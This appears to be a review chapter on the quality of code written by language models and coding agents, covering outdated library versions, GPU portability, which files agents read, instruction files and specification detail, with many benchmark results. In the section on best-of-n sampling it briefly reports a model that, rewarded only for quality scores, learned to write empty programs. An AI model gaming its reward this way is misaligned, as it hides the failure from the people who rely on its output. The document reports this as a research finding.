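Library developers rename and remove functions and change their arguments. A model's training data mixes code written for many versions, so the model may use an outdated call with a current library. *GitChameleon 2.0* (Misra, Islah and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 328 Python problems about changes in 26 libraries, up from 116 problems in the original *GitChameleon* (2024). Each prompt states the version to use. In a problem that required a plot made with Seaborn 0.13.0, GPT-4o mini set the smoothing with the argument `bw`, which that version had replaced with `bw_method` and `bw_adjust`.

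The leading models of the time solved 48% to 51% of the problems, although most of the library versions were old enough to be in their training data. Showing the models the error from one failed test raised GPT-4.1's score from 48.5% to 63.4% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's from 48.8% to 65.9%.

When models choose library versions themselves, they tend to choose old ones. *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 1,000 programming questions from Stack Overflow. When prompted to give a version number beside each import, the typical version a model chose dated from 9 to 31 months before the end of its training data. About 11% of the version numbers did not exist. For example, several models specified version 4.8.0 of the image library OpenCV, whose real version numbers have a fourth part, as in 4.8.0.74.

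The researchers then installed the chosen versions under Python 3.12 and ran a type checker, which looks for calls that do not match the installed library. Depending on the model, 19.7% to 63.2% of answers passed, and GPT-5.4 did best. Failed installations were the most common problem for every model. Some old packages needed `distutils`, a module that Python 3.12 no longer includes. The test was somewhat harsh because any warning from the type checker counted as a failure. The lowest-scoring model also wrote a lot of invalid Python. The models could not try installing anything, so they did not see the failed installations that an agent with a command line would have seen.

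When Wang and colleagues asked for a separate `requirements.txt` file instead, GPT-5.4 gave versions for only 6% of its library uses, compared with 95% in the comments. A list without versions usually installs well today because the package manager picks the newest releases. Next year, the same list may install releases that are incompatible with the code, as pandas 2.0 is with `add_order`.

Models are better at adapting existing code to another library version than at writing new code for that version. In *Environment-Aware Code Generation*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave models a task and an exact set of library versions. In some tasks the model got only a description, and in others it also got code that worked with different versions. The table shows how often the first attempt passed all the tests.

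| Model | Writing new code | Adapting existing code |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 23.9% | 66.2% |
| Llama 3 70B | 18.5% | 57.2% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 27.8% | 53.3% |

Part of the advantage comes from having less to write, because the existing code already shows how to solve the problem and often only a few calls need to change. All three models are also old.

Upgrades in real projects are harder. *Update from Hell* (Luo, He et al., 2026) collects 203 library upgrades in which a human developer had to change the project's own code. In one, the JavaScript library `glob` had replaced `glob.sync(path)` with `globSync(path)`, so every file that used the old form needed editing. GPT-5.5 in GitHub's Copilot command-line agent did best, completing 100 of the 203 upgrades. Agents often updated some of the affected files and missed others. Instructions to read the library's migration notes, update code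 throughout the project and test the result raised the number of successes by 15% for Copilot and 6% for Codex.

### Other makes of GPU

Code for a GPU can depend on the manufacturer. CUDA is the dominant system for programming NVIDIA's GPUs, and it ties programs to NVIDIA's hardware. Kokkos is a C++ library that lets developers write a program once and build it for different processors. Both of these fragments multiply every element of an array by a number:

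```cpp
// CUDA
__global__ void scale(double* x, double a, int n) {
    int i = blockIdx.x * blockDim.x + threadIdx.x;
    if (i < n) x[i] *= a;
}

// Kokkos
Kokkos::parallel_for(n, KOKKOS_LAMBDA(int i) { x(i) *= a; });
```

In the CUDA version, each thread uses its block and thread numbers to work out which element to change. The Kokkos version only marks the loop as parallel. *From Legacy Fortran to Portable Kokkos* (2025) explains that Kokkos hides where the code runs and where its data is stored, so the same program can run on a GPU or an ordinary processor. SYCL and OpenMP offer similar portability. Portable code may not run fast on every machine, and *Evaluating Application Characteristics for GPU Portability Layer Selection* (2026) found that a program's structure can significantly affect how well it performs with a particular portability system.

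Language models have successfully ported large scientific programs. *An Ocean Model Ported by a Large Language Model* (2026) describes how a language model converted the ocean model FESOM2 from Fortran to C and then to C++ with Kokkos. The same source code runs on NVIDIA GPUs, AMD GPUs and CPUs, and in places it matches or beats the speed of the original. In *Migrating a Legacy Scientific Application with an AI Coding Agent* (2026), researchers directed Claude Code, mostly running Fable 5, to move the atmosphere model NICAM from Fortran to Kokkos, and measured the result on NVIDIA and AMD hardware.

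Scores on smaller pieces of code are also fairly high. *Kaizen* (2026) reports that a model trained for this work translated CUDA to OpenMP correctly 79% of the time, and that a version for SYCL reached 81.7% on individual GPU routines. Whole programs must also be built, so *ParEval-Repo* (2025) requires the model to produce working build files as well as translated code, since OpenMP needs the right settings for each compiler and GPU.

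In all these studies, people chose the portable system before the model wrote any code. The results show that models can write portable GPU code, but not whether a model would choose Kokkos over CUDA if asked only for a fast GPU program.

### Porting on request and portability by default

When asked to port code, models did well if the change was small, or if people directed a long project and checked the results. They did much worse on OS-Bench and on library upgrades, where they had to find every affected place in a project in one unsupervised run.

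The second part remains largely untested, because most of the prompts mentioned the target environment or demanded complete dependencies. Vangala and Malik designed a shorter prompt without those demands and expect agents to do worse with it, but they left the comparison for later work. The closest evidence is from OS-Bench, where 28 patches passed on Linux but not on Windows. The prompt there never told the agent to keep Windows working.

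Asking a model to look for portability faults is a poor substitute for running the code. Silva and colleagues gave three small models 90 pieces of Python code, 30 of which had such a fault. GPT-4o mini found 29 of the 30 but also wrongly flagged 39 of the 60 pieces without one, while Grok 4 Fast missed 12 faults. The models repaired 27% to 43% of the faulty pieces when given a general prompt. They repaired 50% to 77% when the prompt suggested a type of fix and, in most cases, included the error message.

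Developers can produce such error messages automatically. Silva and colleagues used a single GitHub workflow file to run each project's tests on all three operating systems. If an agent received those results, it would see a Windows fault as an error message, much like the ones that led Claude to fix its missing C++ libraries. The agent would still miss faults in code that the tests never run, and if the workflow always installed the same library versions, it would also miss faults caused by the next release of pandas.

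## How much of the codebase the model sees

An agent cannot call a helper function in a file that it never opens. A language model can process only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, which holds its instructions, the files it has read and the output of its commands. The projects in SWE-bench average 438,000 lines in 3,010 files, not counting tests, according to *Skip the Compressor* (Yang, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026). At roughly ten tokens a line, that is more than four million tokens, so a window of one million would hold less than a quarter of such a project. An agent therefore searches for words that seem relevant, opens some of the files it finds and works from those.

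Suppose someone asks an agent to remove duplicate customers. It searches for "duplicate" and opens the file that loads the records. The search misses the existing `normalize_email` in the sign-up code, so the agent writes `clean_email`. Its tests pass, so it has no reason to search again. It can also miss a performance constraint if the only sign that the table has a million rows is a comment in another script. Missing relevant code or comments may partly explain why agents on SWE-fficiency so often sped up the wrong function, and it fits the workshop engineers' worry about large, old codebases. But an agent can also read a helper and still not use it, so a good experiment has to record what the agent read as well as what it wrote.

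### Choosing which files to read

Yang and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 the same 300 recent issues, each from a different Python project, and varied only the code in the prompt. The models could not explore the project or run anything. They wrote one patch per issue, and the researchers checked it with the project's tests. For each issue, the prompts in the three middle rows of the table were similar in length.

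| Code in the prompt | Share of the files to edit (GPT-5.6) | Resolved by GPT-5.6 | Resolved by Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 8.7% | 13.0% |
| Fragments that share words with the issue | 58.3% | 29.0% | 34.0% |
| Whole files that share words with the issue | 49.8% | 34.3% | 34.0% |
| Files the model chose from a list of names, plus short extracts from others | 79.0% | 43.7% | 46.7% |
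| The files the developers had edited | 97.0% | 49.3% | 46.3% |

Word matching did badly because the text that most resembles a bug report is often not the code that causes the bug. One report was about some error messages that lacked the `f` that makes Python fill in a variable's value. The search filled the prompt with the project's templates for bug reports, which use similar wording, and left out the faulty file. With GPT-5.6, more than a quarter of the prompts built by word matching contained none of the files that needed editing, compared with 3.4% when the model chose the files itself. Even with the right files, both models failed on about half of the issues.

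Related code also helps with single functions. In *PolyCodeEval* (2026), models wrote more functions that passed every test when they could see the surrounding interfaces and implementations. When they wrote complete projects, an outline of the repository raised the share that passed all the tests but lowered the share that could be built.

Showing the model more code does not always improve its results. *What Context Does a Coding Agent Actually Need to Act?* (Sam-Bodden, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 on the 70 usable issues in SWE-bench Verified that needed changes to several files. The model resolved 19 issues when given the full text of those files, about 25,400 tokens on average, and 25 when most of the code that did not need editing was removed, leaving about 6,900 tokens. The difference could be chance, since repeating a run with identical settings changed the result on six issues.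 The shorter prompts also revealed where to make the change.

Very long prompts can make a model perform worse. *The Spec Growth Engine* (2026) summarises research showing that models recall information worst from the middle of a long input. It also cites a strong model whose score on a long-context software benchmark fell from 29% to 3% as its context window grew from 32,000 to 256,000 tokens. Newer models may handle long inputs better.

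All these experiments scored patches by running tests, so they cannot show whether omitting `normalize_email` from the prompt leads the model to write a duplicate helper.

### Reusing functions that already exist

*Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measures separately whether agents read existing functions and whether they reuse them. Its benchmark, RepoReuse, has 75 tasks in five Python libraries. Each task has five steps, and the agent's own code stays in the project from one step to the next. The instructions describe what the new functions must do but never name the library's internal functions that would help. A reference solution determines which existing functions the agent should use. A function counts as read if the agent opened at least one line of its body, and as reused if the agent's new code calls it.

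On average across eight combinations of model and agent program, agents read 83.6% of the relevant library functions at the first step but only 35.4% at the fifth. Their reuse of those functions fell much less, from about 65% to 61%, perhaps because they copied calls from code they had written earlier.

In every combination, the agents opened at least 98.9% of their own earlier functions, and the instructions listed these functions and encouraged reuse. The reuse rate still fell from 83.9% at the second step to 69.1% at the fifth. A missed reuse is not necessarily a fault, because an agent that chose a different but sound design would also lose marks.

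RepoReuse counts logic as duplicated if the new code calls at least 80% of the functions that an existing function calls, but does not call that function itself. The share of tasks containing such a duplicate rose from 13.8% after the first step to 50.8% after the fifth, while pass rates barely changed. A task stays in the count once it has a duplicate, so this rise does not mean that agents became more careless with each step. If each task had an independent 13.8% chance of gaining a duplicate at every step, about 52% would have one after the fifth.

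Ma and colleagues also varied what the instructions said about the agent's earlier work, using the model Qwen3.7-plus.

| Information about earlier functions | Own functions reused | Tasks with duplicated logic, averaged over steps | Steps that passed every test |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.0% | 65.1% | 30.4% |
| A list of names, locations and purposes | 67.8% | 46.7% | 30.4% |
| The full source code | 29.2% | 70.7% | 27.7% |

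Giving agents a short list more than doubled reuse, whereas giving them the complete code did no better than giving them nothing. Only the list came with encouragement to reuse, so the comparison is not quite fair. However, agents that received the list opened about 14 files per step instead of 28, and their reuse of the library's own functions fell from 58.9% to 50.5%.

There is some evidence of the same habit in real pull requests. *More Code, Less Reuse* (2026) found that agents' pull requests had more code that was written differently from other code but did the same job than people's pull requests had, although reviewers were less negative about the agents' requests. The data come from a single Python project, so they are weak evidence about projects in general. The large-scale repository study counted only matching text, so it would have missed most duplicates of this kind.

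### Conventions in neighbouring files

Agents follow a project's conventions, but mainly those in the files closest to their change. *Precedent or Intent?* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested four agents on adding an endpoint, an address where an application answers one kind of request, to a small web application for managing tasks and projects. Several details had two acceptable forms, such as returning a task's identifier as the number `1` or the text `"1"`. With no existing endpoints to copy, the agents almost always chose the same forms, such as the number. When all six existing endpoints used the opposite forms, the agents followed them in 359 of 360 runs.

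Three of the six endpoints handled tasks, like the new one, and the other three handled projects. When only the task endpoints used the alternative form, agents adopted it in 347 of 360 runs. When only the project endpoints used it, they adopted it in 13. In 45 runs, Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the form of the identifier while at least one project endpoint used text. The project files were in its context in all 45, and in 22 it discussed the conflict before following the task files.

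Copying the nearest example is often sensible, but it will probably lead agents working in an old part of a project to continue its old practices. The prompt included an instruction to follow existing conventions, so agents may be less consistent without it.

Existing code is a poor guide when a team wants to change its practice. Zhu and colleagues wrote every existing endpoint in one form and tested different ways of getting the model to use another. Without guidance, none of 60 runs produced working code in the new form. With a code example, 38 did, and with a written rule that explicitly took precedence over the existing code, 59 did. In four open-source projects, adding such a rule to the project's instruction file raised successes from 0 to 117 out of 120.

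### Evaluations of instruction files

Most coding agents automatically load instruction files, such as `AGENTS.md` or `CLAUDE.md`, at the start of a session. These files typically describe the project's layout, commands and conventions. According to *Harness Engineering* (2026), some agents also load a subfolder's instruction file when the model opens a file in that subfolder.

*Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara et al., 2026) tested whether instruction files help agents complete tasks. It used 300 SWE-bench tasks and 138 new ones from 12 less popular Python projects whose developers had written an instruction file. Files generated by a model lowered the success rate by 0.5% on the first set and 2% on the second, and raised the cost by 20% and 23%. Developers' files raised the success rate by 2.4% and the cost by up to 19%. None of these changes in success rate was statistically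 significant, but the developers' files did significantly better than the generated ones.

The agents took the files into account, using the package manager `uv` 1.6 times per task when a file mentioned it and almost never otherwise. They also ran more tests and read more code, which explains the cost. Overviews of the project's folders did not help them reach the relevant files sooner.

*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) found a similar result on 17 tasks from three projects. Claude Code passed 53.3% of its runs without an instruction file and 55.6% with one, while Codex passed 58.8% without and 56.9% with. The experiment was so small that it would often have missed even a 30-point effect. But Khatri examined the near misses and found that the agents had lacked skill rather than information. One agent's optimisation was complete and correct except for a bug.

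In one project, the file included a warning that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes. With it, Claude ran the suite 2.44 times per task instead of 3.67 and finished about 24% sooner, though on only five tasks. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues, 2026) summarises a study by Lulla and colleagues, which found that agents ran for 28.6% less time when a project had an `AGENTS.md`. The files probably save time when they prevent a slow mistake and waste it when they add unnecessary work.

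Passing tests is also a poor measure of instruction files, whose main use is to convey conventions. Voria and colleagues used scripts to check whether 6,541 commits by agents, in 268 projects, complied with the instruction files then in force. Agents followed instructions more often than not, but tended to follow a given instruction either consistently or never. The files also leave out much of what matters for quality. An earlier analysis of 2,300 such files found that 62.3% gave commands for building or running the project, but only 14.5% mentioned performance.

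### Long lists of rules

Large projects publish many more rules than an instruction file usually contains. To create SWE-CC, Dang, Goh and colleagues (*Correct Code, Broken Contributions?*, 2026) turned the contributor documentation of 12 projects into 823 rules that a program can check. For instance, Django's developers require tests to use `assertIs(x, True)`, but one patch that passed every test used `assertTrue` instead. Four models, each run in two agent programs, worked on 500 tasks. The prompt linked to the documentation and told the agent to consult it first.

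Agents tried to fetch the documentation in only 28.9% of runs and obtained any of the rules in 12.6%. They broke 43.1% of the rules that applied. When the rules were in a local file, agents opened it in 91.6% of runs but still broke about 34% of the rules. The best combination broke nearly 30%.

Zhu and colleagues added only one rule, a single sentence about the code the agent was writing, whereas an average run on SWE-CC involved about 23 rules. Agents already complied with 84% of the language style rules without help, presumably because these resemble common practice. They complied least with rules on AI contributions, such as disclosing the use of AI, which don't affect how the code works. The models were mostly cheaper ones, such as GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.7 Flash, and there was no human comparison.

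Other rules exist only in the way the code behaves. Tiktoken, a library that splits text into tokens, repairs certain malformed characters before encoding the text. *Acquiring and Verifying Repository Norms for Coding Agents* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in which DeepSeek V4 Flash added a way to encode text in overlapping pieces. The model kept the repair where the task description mentioned it but left it out of the new code, which also needed it. The patch still passed all 18 tests.

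He and colleagues built a tool that extracts both written and unwritten rules from a project. Three small models followed 25% to 34% of the rules about areas such as tests, documentation and changelogs without the tool, and 33% to 49% when given the extracted rules. General documentation generated from the same code made almost no difference. This matches the result on RepoReuse, where a short list of functions helped and the full source code did not.

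### Design faults with the whole project available

If models designed code poorly only because they lacked context, they should design well when they write a whole project themselves. In *Beyond Functional Correctness*, Kashif, Li and colleagues (2026) built ten complete applications with Cursor, whose agent can open any file in a project. One researcher gave Cursor a detailed description of each application, had it plan and build one feature at a time, tested the results and reported faults, but wrote no code. The applications met 91% of their requirements and averaged 16,965 lines in 114 files. At ten tokens a line, an average application is about 170,000 tokens, which fits in the context window of many current models.

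CodeScene's tool still found 1,305 design issues in the ten projects, and SonarQube found 3,193, excluding 1,612 false alarms that the researchers removed. Duplicated code, long and complex functions, and poor error handling were among the most common. The study had no human-written versions of the same applications for comparison, so it is unclear whether people would have done better. The published example prompts asked for features, corrections and better-looking screens, not for less duplication, so the study is evidence about default behaviour. Cursor duplicated code even though it had access to every file, but it may not have read them all.

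People also overlook parts of a large codebase. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (Farrag, 2026) analysed 92,042 review comments on agents' pull requests in 2,034 projects. In 6.5% of them, the reviewer named something that already existed elsewhere in the project, such as a function that the agent should have mentioned in the documentation it was changing. The true share is probably higher, because the automatic method misses many such references. The odds of such a comment rose by about 35% with every tenfold increase in the number of code files. They rose similarly for human pull requests in the same projects, so there is no firm evidence that size is a bigger problem for agents than for people.

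Some of the knowledge an agent needs is not in the code. Zhu and colleagues point out that existing code shows what developers chose but rarely why, so an agent often cannot tell a deliberate constraint from an old habit. An agent could also read every file in the customer-records project without learning that next month's import will contain a million rows.

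## How much the specification says

A specification is everything people tell the model about what the code must do and which constraints it must meet. For example, if no file mentions that the code must handle a million-row import next month, a person has to tell the model. A specification may be one sentence or a folder of documents. Researchers have tested whether asking for quality in the specification improves the code, and how precise the request has to be.

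### A wish and a target

Suppose a developer adds "make it efficient" to the request for the function that removes duplicate customers. The model might clean each address once before the loops start, instead of cleaning both addresses in every comparison. If each comparison then took a fifth of the time, a million rows would need nearly three hours instead of 14. The model would have followed the instruction, but the function would still compare every pair of rows and be too slow.

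A measurable target names a workload and a limit, such as a million rows in under ten seconds. A developer can write it as a test:

```python
def test_million_rows():
    rows = [{"email": f"user{i % 900_000}@example.com"}
            for i in range(1_000_000)]
    start = time.perf_counter()
    unique = remove_duplicates(rows)
    assert time.perf_counter() - start < 10
    assert len(unique) == 900_000
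```

The function would have to make 50 billion comparisons a second to meet the target by comparing every pair, so it needs a different method. An agent can also run the test to check whether it has finished. The test needs a timeout, because the original function would run for 14 hours before failing. The agents that did well on optimisation benchmarks had a similar advantage, because each task came with a slow script they could time.

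*More Than a Score* (2025) lists details that a prompt can specify, including the largest input, a complexity target such as O(n log n), the platform and the required error handling. Stating these would have addressed every fault in the function except the duplicate helper.

### Quality requests for short problems

Niu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *On Evaluating the Efficiency of Source Code Generated by LLMs*, tested three prompts that asked for fast code without setting a speed target. One asked for code that was as time-efficient as possible, another had the model write a program and then optimise it, and the last had it name a strategy before optimising. With GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and DeepSeek Coder, average speedups ranged from 1.00 (no change) to 1.18. The researchers counted any rewrite that failed or ran slower as 1.00, so the averages could not show whether a prompt made code worse.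 On two sets of beginner problems, no prompt produced an average speedup above 1.06, because the test inputs are too small for a better algorithm to make much difference.

Asking for quality can also make code less correct. *RobuNFR* (2025) reports that adding a request about design, reliability, readability or performance almost always lowered the share of problems that models solved at the first attempt, by up to 39%.

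In *Does ISO-Grounded NFR Specification Improve LLM Code Generation?*, Pereira (2026) tested whether more detailed quality requests lead to better code. GPT-5.4 wrote solutions to the 164 HumanEval problems with no mention of quality, with a one-line request for it, with a paragraph of constraints and acceptance criteria based on ISO/IEC 25010, and with the same content in JSON. The table shows the results for error handling, one of four qualities in the experiment.

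| Prompt | Passed original tests | Passed extended tests | Style warnings per ten lines | Error-handling statements per ten lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mention of quality | 94.5% | 83.4% | 1.85 | 0.02 |
| One-line request | 95.1% | 81.0% | 0.57 | 0.99 |
| Detailed paragraph | 92.3% | 76.0% | 0.42 | 1.18 |
| Same content in JSON | 93.6% | 78.4% | 0.43 | 1.16 |

GPT-5.4 clearly responded to the request, since it wrote almost no error handling without one. But the average function also grew from about ten lines to 26 with the one-line request and 29 with the paragraph, so much of the fall in warnings per ten lines comes from longer code. Warnings per function fell only from about 1.9 to 1.5 with the one-line request and 1.2 with the paragraph.

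Pereira thinks most of the drop in pass rate on the extended tests comes from functions that reject invalid input with an error when the test expects a value. Such a failure may be careful error handling or a mistake, and HumanEval results don't show which. For the other three qualities, the detailed requests reduced style warnings without significantly changing correctness. Correctness also did not differ significantly between details written as prose and as JSON.

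### Asking for better patches

Sun and colleagues gave models feedback on patches for real projects. They ran GPT-4o, DeepSeek-Reasoner and Claude Sonnet 4 in the same agent on SWE-bench Lite, a 300-issue subset of SWE-bench. The models resolved 16%, 20% and 36% of the issues, and all three succeeded on 17 of them. The researchers then gave each model its own working patches for those 17 issues and asked it to improve their maintainability, security, running time or memory use, one quality at a time.

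The prompts for maintainability and security listed the problems CodeQL found and their locations, while the prompts for time and memory only named the quality to improve. Every prompt told the model to put correctness first, but many new patches no longer worked. After the security request, only two of GPT-4o's 17 patches still resolved their issues. The table shows how many working patches got better, stayed the same or got worse on the quality named in the prompt.

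| Quality requested | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-Reasoner | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maintainability | 5 better, 4 same, 0 worse | 1 better, 12 same, 1 worse | 1 better, 13 same, 2 worse |
| Security | Too few working patches | 1 better, 11 same, 0 worse | 1 better, 12 same, 1 worse |
| Memory | 7 better, 1 worse | 8 better, 8 worse | 14 better, 0 worse |

Some requests had the opposite of the intended effect. After the maintainability request, Claude's patch for one Django issue went from 3 maintainability findings to 44. Other requests harmed a different quality. A request for speed raised the memory use of one GPT-4o patch from about 21 to 177 megabytes.

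Most of the new patches ran faster, but probably not because of the request. In one case, the tests took 38.8 seconds on GPT-4o's original patch and about 14 seconds on each new patch, whether the request was for speed, maintainability or memory. The researchers timed everything on a laptop and did not record what else it was running.

The comparison with human patches has a similar weakness. Before any request to improve quality, each model's 17 patches triggered more than 400 maintainability recommendations, compared with 30 for the human patches. But one issue in xarray, a Python data library, accounts for more than 380 of each model's recommendations. On the other 16 issues, each model's patches triggered 30 to 39. The xarray count roughly halved in every new patch that still worked, whichever quality the prompt asked for. The experiment is good evidence that rewriting a working patch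 is risky, but it covered only 17 fairly easy issues and three old models, so it cannot show how much feedback helps.

### Best-of-n sampling

Methods for improving generated code often call the model several times, for example to write a program, criticise it and revise it. Comparing these methods with a single attempt is unfair, because extra calls might help however they are used. A simple alternative way to use the calls is best-of-*n* sampling, which generates *n* independent programs and keeps one.

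Kadam's version discards programs that fail the example tests in the prompt, runs static analysis tools on the rest, and keeps the program with the lowest weighted count of findings. If 30% of a model's programs are clean, four independent attempts include at least one clean program 1 − 0.7⁴ = 76% of the time. A method that uses four calls therefore has to beat 76%, not the 30% for a single attempt.

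For the customer-records function, this ranking would favour a program that logs a failed save, because Pylint and Bandit both warn about `except Exception: pass`. It would probably not help with the duplicate `clean_email`, which such tools miss.

### Ten techniques at equal budgets

Kadam's review found few comparisons of this kind. Only 70 of its 628 studies examined any quality other than the one they targeted, so the effect of a speed technique on readability, for instance, is usually unknown. Nearly three in ten of the reported gains on the target quality came without a result for correctness.

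Kadam then tested ten techniques on Claude Opus 5.5, gpt-oss-120b and two Gemma 4 models, with budgets of one, four, eight and 16 model calls per task. Three involved further training, which Kadam could apply only to the Gemma models. The table gives the maintainability results of the other seven for Opus 5.5, with a single attempt for comparison. Issues are SonarQube findings per thousand lines, and the judge is a language model that rates code from 1 to 5.

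| Technique | Calls | Issues | Cognitive complexity | Judge's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single attempt | 1 | 21.4 | 7.68 | 4.30 |
| General quality instruction | 4 | 20.0 | 7.53 | 4.42 |
| Plan before coding | 4 | 18.7 | 7.32 | 4.59 |
| Model criticises its own code | 4 | 20.5 | 7.54 | 4.31 |
| Separate reviewer | 4 | 17.8 | 7.01 | 4.47 |
| Retrieved style guides and examples | 4 | 17.3 | 7.66 | 4.52 |
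| Repeated feedback from static analysis | 4 | 7.8 | 7.75 | 4.53 |
| Best-of-4 | 4 | 15.3 | 7.26 | 4.73 |

With only one call, the quality instruction raised the number of issues per thousand lines by 4.0 to 7.1 on all four models and left complexity and the judge's scores almost unchanged. Its gains with four calls came from the ranking step, which Kadam also used to choose among the programs written with the instruction.

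Pereira found fewer warnings after a one-line request, which seems to contradict this, but Pereira's baseline never mentioned quality. All of Kadam's maintainability prompts, including the single-attempt one, already contained the benchmark's requirement, such as a naming rule or a length limit. Kadam's result therefore shows that a general instruction adds little to a specific one. Asking can still help, as on SlopCodeBench, where the prompts that reduced erosion listed particular faults to avoid.

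Best-of-4 has an advantage on SonarQube's issue count, which includes reports from the tools used for the ranking. Kadam therefore gives more weight to four measures not used in the ranking: cognitive complexity, the judge's score and two security benchmarks that test programs as they run. Across these measures and the four models, best-of-4 matched or beat the instruction, planning, self-criticism, the reviewer and retrieval in at least 13 of 16 comparisons each.

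Repeated feedback from static analysis halved the issue count of best-of-4, but the judge rated the resulting code lower for all four models. A model can remove a warning without improving the design. The review describes a user study in which reviewers rejected 55% of revisions that had passed CodeQL. In another study, a model rewarded only for quality scores learned to write empty programs, which contain no faults for a tool to detect.

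Several techniques also seemed to make code less correct. With static analysis feedback, Opus 5.5 solved 90.2% of HumanEval+ problems, down from 96.4% with a single attempt. On contest problems published after the models' training, no technique made a significant difference to correctness. Kadam interprets the HumanEval+ losses cautiously because the problems are probably in the training data and a model that already solves 96% of them has little room to improve.

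### 66 published techniques and 13 models

A second experiment tested 66 published techniques on one model, Gemma 4 31B. Compared with a single attempt, 51 improved every measure of the quality they targeted. Compared with best-of-*n*, only one was significantly better on its main measure, and 22 were significantly worse. With 66 comparisons, one or two significant improvements would be likely by chance.

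The budgets in this experiment were only roughly equal. Best-of-*n* averaged 4.2 calls, while the published techniques used from one to at most 16. Kadam also compared each family of techniques with best-of-*n* at a similar number of calls. On a looser standard that ignores statistical error, the number of techniques ahead rose from 16 to 19, so the unequal budgets explain little of the result.

The choice of measure mattered more. All 22 efficiency techniques produced programs that ran faster than those from a single attempt, but only nine improved a score based on the number of processor instructions. Kadam trusts the instruction counts more, citing measurements in which running time varied by about 12% between runs and instruction counts by 0.03%. Of the 29 security techniques, 23 produced code that triggered fewer warnings from a rule-based detector than code from best-of-*n* did, but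 only six produced more programs that both worked and were secure.

Kadam also compared 13 models, giving each a single attempt per task. Models that solved more of the new contest problems had far fewer maintainability issues (a correlation of −0.96) and did better on security tests (0.95 and 0.97), but their code was hardly more efficient (0.22 and 0.15). On GSO and SWE-fficiency, where speed is the stated goal, models that were better at ordinary repository tasks also did much better (0.95 and 0.98). Newer models have apparently become much better at making code fast on request, but on short problems their code is barely faster than that of weaker models.

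Kadam, the study's only author, used a language model to screen the papers and extract their results, then reviewed those results. The extraction differed from an independent check on 20.9% of the audited fields. Claude Opus 5.5 was both a tested model and the judge, although GPT-6.1 Sol, a second judge from another company, gave broadly similar ratings. The human raters were Kadam and colleagues from the same company. The budgets counted calls rather than tokens, so long and short calls counted equally. These problems make small differences unreliable, but they are unlikely to explain why so few of the 66 techniques beat best-of-*n*.

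### Vague requests and clarifying questions

Real requests often leave out much more than a speed requirement. *RealSWE* (2026) removed parts of requests to see which ones coding agents need. Rewriting bug reports in a different style made no difference on average. Removing details such as the code that reproduces the bug and the reporter's environment changed the share of bugs fixed by only 1.8 percentage points. Stating the desired behaviour consistently helped. For feature requests, removing the reason for the change lowered the success rate by 3.4 points.

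An agent could ask for missing details. *Ambig-SWE* (2025), which uses vaguer versions of SWE-bench Verified issues, found that models had trouble telling vague instructions from complete ones. When they did ask a simulated user questions, their results on vague issues improved by up to 74%.

*SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies larger jobs, using 100 tasks built from software projects on the freelance site Upwork that each cost a client at least $4,000. The agent starts with an incomplete request and can question a language model that plays the client and knows all the requirements. The agent then writes the software without further help and succeeds only if every acceptance test passes.

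| What the agent knew | GPT-5.6 Luna | GLM-5.3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| The first request and the project files | 6% | 5% |
| The same, plus answers to its questions | 49% | 39% |
| The complete requirements | 75% | 71% |

The first row is low partly because the initial request left out details that the tests depend on, such as how to start the program, which an agent cannot always guess. The agents' questions recovered only half to two-thirds of the gap between the first request and the complete requirements. When Li and colleagues later quizzed the agents, the nine models they tested were wrong about 2.8% to 6.4% of even the requirements that the client had fully explained. GPT-6 Astra did best, completing 67% of the tasks after asking its questions.

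These experiments mostly measure how well agents ask questions when prompted to. Li and colleagues instructed their agents to clarify important details, and *LHAW* (2026) similarly warned its agents that the task might lack critical information. The scores also measure whether the software works, not whether it is fast or easy to change. One question about the number of customer records would prevent the 14-hour run, but none of these studies reports how often agents ask such questions.

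### Written specifications for agents

In specification-driven development, developers and agents write down what the software should do before an agent implements it. For *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced*, Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues (2026) collected 470,795 specification files from 73,030 public GitHub projects and interviewed 21 practitioners, eight of whom make tools for this kind of development. They found that implementation detail may help agents but makes a specification go out of date sooner. The practitioners mostly described checking code against its specification when they completed a change, not throughout the project.

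More detailed specifications help agents write correct code. *LoLBench* (2026) asked agents to make large changes, described either in an abstract proposal or in a specification with explicit implementation guidance. Claude Code running Opus 5 had a pass rate of 52.7% on the tests for the new behaviour when given the proposals, and 72.7% when given the specifications. Part of that gain comes from decisions that somebody had already made for the agent. Agents working from the proposals often failed to find all the files and functions they needed to change.

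Other gains are smaller. The agent in *CodeSpec* (2026) works from executable specifications, which a computer can run as checks. On 200 feature requests, it passed an average of 49.9% of the tests, compared with 43.4% for a simple agent using the same model. But it fully completed only three more tasks than the simple agent (28 versus 25) and cost nearly twice as much. *Spec Kit Agents* (Taghavi and Bhavani, 2026) added steps that check each stage of the work, from specification to code, against the existing project. This raised a language model's rating of the results by 0.15 on a five-point scale.

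There is less evidence about other qualities. According to *The EPIC Framework for Spec-Driven Development* (2026), projects with better specifications tended to have fewer bugs per thousand lines and less complex code. Both correlations were weak, at about −0.2, and may only reflect that careful teams write both better specifications and better code. One interviewee's team had specified only the database, and the agents copied its structure into the rest of the program because they had nothing else to follow.

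Agents also write many specifications. In GitHub's Spec Kit, a popular tool, the agent drafts the specification from a short description and the developer reviews it. *Is This Code Mine?* (2026), a study of student projects, found that agents had committed every specification in six of the projects. The students and their agents revised only 12% of the specifications after work on the code began. In one project, 13 of the 17 specifications were eight-word placeholders.

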